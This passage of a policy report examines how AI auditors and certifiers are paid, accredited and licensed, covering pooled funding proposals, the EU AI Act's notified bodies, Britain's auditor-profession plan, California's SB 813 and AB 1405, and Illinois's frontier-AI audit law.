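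The mildest remedy leaves A in charge but bans fees that depend on the result. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it paid some private consultants for testing but did not make payment conditional on their findings (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies went a little further by requiring payment upfront. Such rules stop a client from withholding the fee over an unfavorable result, but the client can still choose a different assessor the next year.

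Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying assessors more for finding more failures, since that would reward exaggeration. Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided both dangers by rewarding auditors for matching an independent measurement, whatever the result. AI schemes could copy it for tests with a numerical result.

Limits on selling advice address a different conflict of interest. If C has helped A design its bias controls, C is judging its own work when it audits them, and A can threaten to cancel the advisory contract as well as the audit. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restrict what else auditors or rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess. The same rule would be sensible for AI certifiers, but largely the same people are able to advise on AI safety and to assess it, so a strict version would shrink an already small pool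 of assessors. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its embedded assessors.

Another popular idea is compulsory rotation, which requires clients to change auditors periodically. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported it for company auditors in the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress left it out. Gujarat limited auditors to three years per plant, and they still made up their readings. If the client picks the replacement, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work.

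### Letting someone else choose

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, whom it calls a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but either the firm or the FCA can appoint the expert. When the FCA appoints, the expert has no reason to court the firm's future business.

This is a good model for investigating a specific concern, such as repeated complaints that A's tool rejects qualified women. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an AI regulator would first have to define what justifies ordering a review. Because such a review follows a concern, it could not replace routine assessment of systems that nobody has complained about yet.

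For routine work, Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund. It would operate as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance, on a scale that reflects how many models they have, how often they change them and how complicated the assessments are.
2. One body decides which independent verification organisations (IVOs) are qualified. A fund administrator inside that body, but with its own governance, collects the money. Neither companies nor IVOs have any say in governing it.
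3. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee first considers competence, security and conflicts of interest, and compares prices only among plans that are good enough. If several qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The company can object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays the IVO at agreed milestones, provided that competent evaluators did the work and followed the plan or justified any changes.

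Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating assessments and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. This reserve is the part of the proposal most like Gujarat's re-checks, and it may be as valuable as the pooling. Other money would pay for developing methods, training evaluators and publishing combined findings. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would examine its accounts every year.

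Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation organisations that could receive assignments and grants from such a fund, so their employers have an interest in its creation. The precedents they cite therefore deserve a close look, though this interest is no reason to dismiss the design.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies. It is supervised by the SEC and funded by a compulsory levy on companies and broker-dealers. But the levy funds only this oversight, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB therefore shows that a legislature can make an industry pay for oversight, but not that an administrator can assign audits well. The fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews are a closer match, because a company cannot choose a different reviewer. But the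 FDA is a public agency and makes the decision itself.

Voluntary pools are weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, so Meta cannot simply stop paying a member it dislikes. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a similar fund for AI would rely on companies' goodwill.

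A compulsory fund would replace many customers with one powerful one. IVOs that depended on it for work would have reason to please its administrator, who might prefer assessors that cause no trouble or share the government's views. Published rules and rotation would reduce this danger, as would random assignment among qualified bidders, which worked in Gujarat but which Kalkar and colleagues do not propose. Bidding for every job could also be too slow when a developer will replace its model in two months. Few of the necessary institutions exist yet.

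A simpler version might be enough for hiring software, in which A pays a fixed fee, the administrator draws C's name from a list of qualified certifiers, and another certifier repeats some of C's tests. Frontier models probably need longer assignments and a bigger budget, because few teams can do the work and each takes time to become useful.

### METR and OpenAI's free credits

An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing from those companies.

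METR took no fee for its report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth. It used AI agents to analyze more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI therefore supplied both the AI under investigation and the main tool for investigating it, and the two may share blind spots.

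The credits look less worrying than a fee of the same size would be, because METR couldn't pay salaries with them and disclosed them in the report. Still, without the credits, an investigator who couldn't raise $400,000 elsewhere would have had to read far less of the evidence. A pooled fund could remove this dependence by buying the computing itself, ideally from a competitor of the company under investigation, if security rules allowed the transcripts to leave the company.

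METR's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill would be harder to remove. After OpenAI commented on the report, METR corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relations with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. More donations would not have solved this, because OpenAI would still have been free to invite a different investigator, or none, next time.

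## How accreditors and EU member states approve certifiers

Whoever pays a certifier, somebody has to decide whether it is fit for the work. Under the older approach, an accreditor examines the certifier and the government acts on the accreditor's finding. The EU has based part of its AI Act on this approach. Britain also has an accreditor, but the government's recent AI policy focuses on the skills of individual auditors and doesn't license anyone.

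### How an accreditor examines a certifier

A certifier applies to an accreditor for approval to do a particular kind of work, such as certifying AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, the accreditor first reviews the certifier's documents, including its audit procedures, its safeguards against conflicts of interest and its evidence that its auditors are competent. The accreditor's assessors then visit the certifier's offices to see whether staff follow the procedures. They also watch the certifier's auditors at work with a client, a step known as witnessing.

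Suppose the client is company A, and C's auditor asks for the bias test from the March release. D's assessor notes whether the auditor asked for the right record, understood it and followed up on any weak answer. The assessor does not test A's ranking tool or judge whether it is biased.

The certifier has to address any failings the accreditor finds, and people at the accreditor who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation. Accreditation lasts five years at most, and the accreditor has to return to check the certifier at least every two years. If the certifier's work deteriorates, the accreditor can narrow, suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation. The certifier could then lose most of its customers, but this would not settle whether the certificates it had already issued were correct.

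An EU regulation of 2008 requires each national accreditor to undergo peer evaluation by accreditors from other countries. It also allows each member state only one national accreditor, which may not operate for profit or compete with certifiers. The reviewers know the work well, but they may be reluctant to be harsh because they can expect to be reviewed in return. Having a single accreditor also prevents a certifier from seeking a more lenient one in its own country, as it can in the United States, where several accreditors compete.

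### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for AI to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Most importantly, the people who plan, carry out and review audits of AI management systems must understand AI. The general standard was not written with AI in mind, and a firm could meet it with auditors who had spent their careers on factory quality control.

The standard also has rules on impartiality. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme grades an audit's independence in three respects: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share the client's technology, and whether the client could have altered the evidence. They find that the standard's rules cover only the first. C could therefore analyse A's records with an AI model from the same family as the one inside A's tool, using logs that A controls, and still meet these rules.

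The new standard also does not change what the certificate covers. C checks A's procedures, and D, the accreditor, checks how C does this, so D is two steps removed from the ranking tool.

### What accreditation can and cannot detect

Accreditation is reasonably good at exposing a certifier that has no qualified staff, lets its sales team decide who passes, or has never written down how it reaches a verdict. Employer B could not discover any of this alone. D's approval also covers only a stated kind of work, so a firm can't rely on its reputation in food safety when it moves into AI.

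It is much worse at exposing a wrong certificate. Suppose C issues 200 certificates a year and ten of them are wrong. If D witnesses four of the audits, chosen at random, it has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad audits. C's auditors will probably also take more care while D is watching. Even if D does attend a bad audit, it may see the auditor follow the procedure correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because nobody thought to run a test that was needed.

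Regular requalification did not stop Gujarat's pollution auditors from inventing readings, and the rules that made them more honest included unannounced re-checks. Accreditors already use something similar for laboratories: proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. D could give AI testers a ranking tool with a known bias planted in it and see who finds it. This would suit tests with a numerical answer better than judgements about management, but D would learn something about whether C's findings are true.

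### Which systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as rules on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, usually the developer, has to show that a system complies before selling it. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the requirements will almost certainly apply to A's tool.

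A will not need a certifier, however. Article 43, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the amended Act, tells providers of hiring tools to assess themselves. Only some kinds of system go to a notified body, the EU's name for a certifier that a member state has approved:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
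| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Safety components of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

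Biometric systems here means systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by bodily traits or infer their emotions. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. If a biometric system needs outside assessment and is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

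AI inside a product is assessed as part of the procedure the product already undergoes. A manufacturer that may currently assess its own product by following harmonised standards can continue to do so only if it also applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications for all the AI requirements. A convenience feature makes the product high-risk only if the feature's failure would endanger someone.

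Lawmakers left most other uses to self-assessment because existing certifiers knew product safety but had little experience with risks such as discrimination. That was a fair description of the market, but their decision leaves job applicants without the compulsory outside assessment that is supposed to protect outsiders like them. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other listed uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

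B will at least be able to tell from the CE mark whether a notified body was responsible for the assessment. Every high-risk system must carry this mark, by which the provider declares that the system complies with EU law. If a notified body was responsible, its identification number follows the mark, but the mark on A's tool will have no number.

### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Approval runs through a national "notifying authority", which each member state has to name. If C wants to assess emotion-recognition systems, for example, it goes through these steps:

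1. C applies to the authority in the country where it is based and lists the kinds of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It encloses an accreditation certificate if it has one, or other documents proving its competence if it does not.
2. The authority compares C with the Act's requirements. The member state may give this job to the national accreditor. The final decision has to come from people who did not carry out the assessment.
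3. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object if C is accredited, and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, C can start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

Accreditation is therefore optional, but the shorter wait gives certifiers a reason to get it. The longer period also gives other countries time to examine evidence that no accreditor has vouched for.

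C must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and it needs permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI. It may subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for the subcontractor's work. But the Act lets the provider choose any notified body for a biometric assessment, so C still has a commercial reason to accommodate the provider.

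The approval is fairly specific. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, introduced codes for kinds of product, biometric use and technology. C might be approved for emotion recognition from images and video using conventional machine learning, but not for generative AI. The codes are coarser for newer systems. AI agents share a single code with every other "emerging" technology, although a firm that can test a shopping agent may know little about one that controls equipment.

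### Challenge and removal

If the notifying authority has good reason to think that a certifier no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties, it must investigate without delay and hear the certifier's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the certifier's designation. If it does, the certifier has ten days to tell its clients.

The Commission can also investigate. If it concludes that C is unfit, it asks the member state to act, and if the state does nothing, the Commission can remove C. This power matters because a certificate from a lenient country's notified body is valid throughout the EU, and that country may be reluctant to close down a local business.

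Removing C does not automatically cancel its certificates. The authority must identify the ones C should never have issued and make C suspend or withdraw them. It reports to the Commission and the other member states within three months. If the authority fully withdraws C's designation, the remaining certificates stay valid for nine months, provided that a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The nine months can be extended.

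Unlike private accreditation, the Act requires a public authority to review the certificates a certifier has issued, but only after the authority finds that the certifier has fallen short. Before then, the authority can demand the certifier's files, but the Act does not require anyone to repeat a sample of its tests.

### What the certificate covers and how long it lasts

For a biometric system, the notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation. Annex VII of the Act lets it see training and test data where it needs to. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body has to run adequate tests of its own, and as a last resort it can get access to the trained model. This process examines the product much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires, though a notified body that wants to please its client may accept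 the provider's tests too readily.

The resulting certificate identifies the provider and the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. It should contain enough information for others to evaluate whether the system complies.

A certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product, and renewal requires a reassessment. The notified body also audits the provider's quality system periodically. If the provider makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require one. This is a sensible way to keep certificates from expiring at every update, but its effect depends on how broadly a provider can describe future changes.

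Notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused, withdrawn or restricted. A rejected provider could still apply to another body, but that body should know about the refusal, even if buyers do not.

Under an unusual rule in the 2026 amendment, the Commission is responsible for the third-party assessment of a high-risk system if the provider built it on its own general-purpose model and the system needs such an assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which it chooses and which acts on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. If the notified body does the job badly, the Commission can end the arrangement at once. The market is small and in practice will mostly involve biometric systems, because the European Parliament and Council left AI in regulated products out of this part of the Commission's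 remit.

### After the system goes on sale

The provider signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and takes responsibility for the system's compliance, whether or not a notified body took part. For most listed uses, including hiring, it also registers the system in an EU database. It must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so A might have to report that its tool had unlawfully rejected women, even though nobody was physically hurt.

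National market surveillance authorities can investigate systems on sale, order corrections and take systems off the market. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain A's documentation through these authorities. B must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, which gives them a role in the process that they don't have under voluntary certification.

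These later checks may reveal more about certificate quality than accreditation does, because they start from what the system did. An authority that finds a dangerous biometric system with a valid certificate has evidence against the notified body as well as the provider.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Most of this is not yet in operation. The July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers therefore have some incentive to release a version in November 2027 and avoid significant changes to its design.

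The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on missing standards and late national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development a week later.

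EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Other articles set the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Until harmonised standards or official specifications cover those too, all makers of biometric systems will need an assessment by a notified body, or a public authority acting as one, instead of assessing themselves. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, according to a Council of the European Union document, but the final law has fixed dates. If the standards are delayed again, demand for notified bodies will rise just as the rules take effect.

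The number of notified bodies under the Act in early December 2026 is unclear, but it was probably very small and may have been zero. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list. In May 2026 Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, thought designation might not begin until early 2027, because EU and national implementing rules had to come first. The July amendment supplied the codes that applicants need, so some countries may have been able to start sooner.

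The rules on designation had applied since August 2025, but many countries were not ready to use them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how member states chose their authorities, found that most were behind schedule a week before the rules took effect. In October 2025, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*, Team-NB warned that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" regulation of AI devices. Team-NB's members stand to gain from easier designation, but their complaint matches the lawmakers' account of the delays.

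As a stopgap, bodies already approved under laws on products such as medical devices may also assess the AI requirements if their existing approval included a check of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and a single application can cover both laws where the product law allows it. The amendment's preamble describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the AI requirements for products apply in August 2028, but the article sets only the deadline for applying. Manufacturers who want certificates ready by August 2028 will need to know which reading is right.

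The stopgap avoids a bottleneck, but it relies on approvals that member states granted for other work. A body that is excellent at checking a heart monitor's electronics may not know how to test whether the monitor's software misses heart attacks in women.

### General-purpose models

The Commission directly supervises general-purpose models themselves, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. Under the Act, notified bodies don't assess these models, and their developers don't get an EU certificate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but they work for the Commission and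 do not issue certificates.

According to European Parliament Research, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards for these models. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. If A builds its ranking tool on another company's language model, A assesses the tool, a national authority supervises the tool, and the Commission is responsible for supervising the model.

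### Britain's plan for a profession without licences

The British government plans a lighter approach than the EU's. It plans to start with individual auditors and leave certificates for them until later, and AI auditors will not need state permission to practise.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology examined the prospects for such a profession in *Going pro?*, based on interviews with 15 auditors, evaluators and experts in standards and training. The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each, and about who should certify auditors or accredit their firms. They also doubted that certification alone would make practice consistent or effective.

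Some of them also worried that clients could resist questions that go beyond what a standard tells an auditor to examine. If the standard requires only bias tests by sex and race, an auditor who also wants to look at career breaks may have to argue for the time to do so.

*Going pro?* recommends certifying auditors in separate tracks, because someone who audits lending models needs different knowledge from someone who audits social media. The tracks resemble the EU's codes for notified bodies, but would apply to individuals rather than organisations. The paper's fifteen interviews can't show whether such certificates would improve audits, and nobody has yet compared audits done with and without them.

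The British plan is flexible. The law doesn't have to define an AI auditor before the methods have settled, and a good small firm doesn't have to wait for a government to designate it. The plan's main weakness is demand, because the interviewees expected regulation to be one of the main forces behind professionalisation, and Britain has no general law that makes companies buy AI audits. The EU's difficulty is supply, since a legal duty is on its way and few bodies have been approved to carry it out.

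Certifying individuals could also make auditors personally accountable, which accreditation does not. An accreditor can suspend a certifier, but the auditor who approved a bad system can move to another firm. A professional body could strike that auditor off, and the threat might help an honest auditor resist pressure from a client or an employer. The body would need the power to obtain the audit file, though, and some way to find out that the system was bad.

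## How US states and Congress would license AI verifiers

American lawmakers have relied much less on accreditors than the EU has. California will write its own criteria for AI verifiers and decide which organisations meet them, and a draft bill in Congress would give a federal agency a similar job. Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an auditor every year, but it won't approve the auditors.

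### What a Californian verifier has to submit

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown the agency it can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, universities, nonprofits, partnerships and individuals can apply.

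Suppose certifier C wants to become an IVO. Its application must include:

- its qualifications
- information showing that it meets the agency's published criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
- any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate

The proposed methods are probably the most informative part. If C plans to test hiring tools only on CVs without career breaks, the agency could notice this before it designates C. But the law doesn't set out how to tell a good method from a bad one, and the agency doesn't have to prescribe any methods. Two IVOs could test company A's ranking tool in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, even though both followed the methods they had proposed.

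In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess AI risks, whether it has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency can add to these, for instance by requiring a proficiency test.

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO. That deadline doesn't cover designating IVOs, so the first one could appear well after it.

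### The rules on payment and independence

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO can't rely on the company for its operations or management, and it must reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

These rules are mild. A can still choose C, negotiate the fee and switch to a different IVO next year. The law has nothing like the random assignment or central payment that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, where the market rate didn't cover a proper audit.

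Independence will be harder to define for frontier models. METR, for example, relied on free OpenAI credits when it investigated an incident at OpenAI. The agency may have to decide whether an assessor that needs such credits depends on the company for its operations. A strict interpretation could disqualify some of the most capable assessors unless someone else pays for their computing.

### What the state will learn about an IVO's work

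Starting a year after its designation, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes any changes to its application and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

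The report doesn't have to include any findings. C could examine 40 hiring tools in a year, find serious bias in 30 of them, and file a complete report that mentions none of this. If A failed with two IVOs and passed with a third, the state might never learn of the failures. The obvious remedy would be a register of applications and refusals. The law doesn't require reporting to one, though the agency could perhaps make it a condition of designation.

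The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

All of these grounds for removal concern the IVO's own conduct. Passing a system that later hurts people is not a ground by itself, although several such cases might suggest incompetence. This protects a careful assessor from losing its designation through bad luck. But the annual reports won't show the agency these failures, so it needs another way to learn about them.

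### No duty to hire one

SB 813 doesn't require any AI company to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. It also doesn't give IVOs a right to see a company's models or records, so an IVO would see only what the company agreed to show it.

California's law ensures only that the state will have a way to designate AI assessors, so an assessment will happen only if someone wants it and pays for it. Some descriptions of the law suggest that it guarantees or requires assessments. In *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney promised that his bill would "ensure the creation of independent, third-party assessments of AI", though the same release calls the framework voluntary. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell,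 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements".

The agency must also state on its website that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system. The disclaimer doesn't cover the IVOs, whose expertise the state does vouch for. An employer who reads that a "state-designated" organisation has checked a hiring tool may not notice the distinction.

### How the standards commission disappeared

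SB 813 was originally much more ambitious. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that would have certified AI models and applications. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one, for three years at a time. Certification would also have protected developers in some lawsuits.

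The committee's staff found several weaknesses in this version. It set no threshold for how independent an applicant had to be, and applicants would have audited their own independence. The attorney general could accept or reject an applicant's plan for managing risk, but couldn't change it. He could revoke a designation if a certified system caused significant harm, but the final law omits this ground.

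Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified for designation and that it was one of them. It was therefore lobbying for a market it hoped to enter. In its *Open Letter*, which presents scholars' support for the original bill, Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. That addresses the conflict of interest that corporate funding would create, but not the one created by its hope of being designated.

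In January 2026 lawmakers replaced the attorney general's role with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission and dropped the protection in lawsuits. IVOs would still have issued certificates and withdrawn them from systems that no longer met their requirements, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

By June the bill centred on the commission. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the plan. The commission's seven members, drawn from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour, accountancy and the attorney general's office, would have written two kinds of standard. These were a "minimum compliance standard" covering what state law required and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond those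 requirements. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field to judge standards for all of them. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards were advice or regulation, or whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rule-making procedure. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft the standards for it to consider.

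On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided to pass the bill after removing "contingency language" (*Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026). Until then, the bill had depended on the enactment of a companion bill, AB 1405. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both kinds of standard, according to a letter the Business Software Alliance (2026) sent the next day. Responsibility moved to the Government Operations Agency. The bill kept the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Six days later the legislature gave final approval, by 53 to 4 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate.

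These late changes still cause confusion. GovBuddy's summary describes the commission as though it existed, but the legal text directly below doesn't mention it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the successive versions, which makes the changes easier to follow.

Dropping the commission matters more than changing the agency. Under the June version, a public body would have set criteria for judging whether a system's risk was acceptable for its purpose and for the people it affected. Under the final law, the state judges the assessor but lets the assessor propose the measure. Choosing a measure of fairness is partly a political decision, and where no other law settles it, C and its client may make that decision themselves.

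### A register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law.

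This definition is fairly narrow. An auditor who checked controls against discrimination would need to register if state law required those controls. A laboratory that tested whether a language model could help someone build a weapon might not, because it would be testing the model's abilities rather than required controls. Voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 audits could also fall outside it, depending on whether they covered controls that state law required.

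To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are. It doesn't have to pass an examination or prove that it has done an audit before. The register is much less selective than SB 813's designation, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. An IVO that conducts covered audits will presumably need to register too, so California would vouch for its expertise through designation while stating that its registration is not an endorsement.

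The rules on how to conduct an audit are stricter than the entry requirements:

- An auditor may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who held a responsible job at the client, in the area under audit, during the previous 12 months.
- Its report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that it did not assess and any gaps in its access or evidence.
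- It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The third rule would help with a common problem. If the auditor wrote "we did not test applicants with career breaks" in its report on A's tool, the report would be more useful to employer B than most certificates. But the auditor only has to give the report to A, and the law doesn't require A to show it to B, the agency or the public.

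Lawmakers weakened one safeguard in the final version. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and accept an offer from the client a few days later.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its requirements on independence and, if they cover the required subjects, on reporting. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. Accountants have long-established ethical rules and a board that can discipline them, which is more than most AI auditors have, but neither guarantees that an accountant will recognise a badly designed bias test.

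Any person can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. A rejected applicant could use this route if they found out that an audit had taken place. This gives them more of a role than they have under most certification schemes. The agency may investigate but doesn't have to. It can remove an auditor who has broken the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them.

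The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If only a few dozen auditors register, either the fees will be very high or the state will have to pay for much of the register itself.

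### Illinois requires audits but licenses nobody

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty and the main duties for developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

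The audit duty applies to developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models, governs itself and handles risks from its own internal use of models. Every year it must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied. The duty would not cover a company like A, which makes one hiring tool.

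According to a summary by the Assembly committee in California, the auditor in Illinois must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and set out their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Illinois auditors have the right to all the material they reasonably need, which Californian IVOs lack.

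The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, developers must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. They are trivial for the largest developers, and a published finding of non-compliance might worry them more.

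One weakness of the law is how it handles the choice of auditor. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no agency checks in advance whether it is competent. Accountants have generally accepted standards for auditing accounts, but no comparable standards exist yet for deciding whether a company has properly assessed the risk that its model will escape human control, so each auditor will have to rely heavily on its own judgement.

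The other weakness is that the audit mainly compares a developer with its own framework. A company that sets modest safety targets and meets them could get a better report than one that sets demanding targets and misses a few. The law requires every framework to address certain subjects, which limits how little it can cover, but a developer can substantially comply without being adequately safe. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness.

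An earlier draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, included a similar duty. It would have required annual audits, with the results going to the attorney general, but the final law left them out. As of July 2026, the Assembly committee counted several other California bills that had dropped an audit requirement or were still pending, and none that had become law with one.

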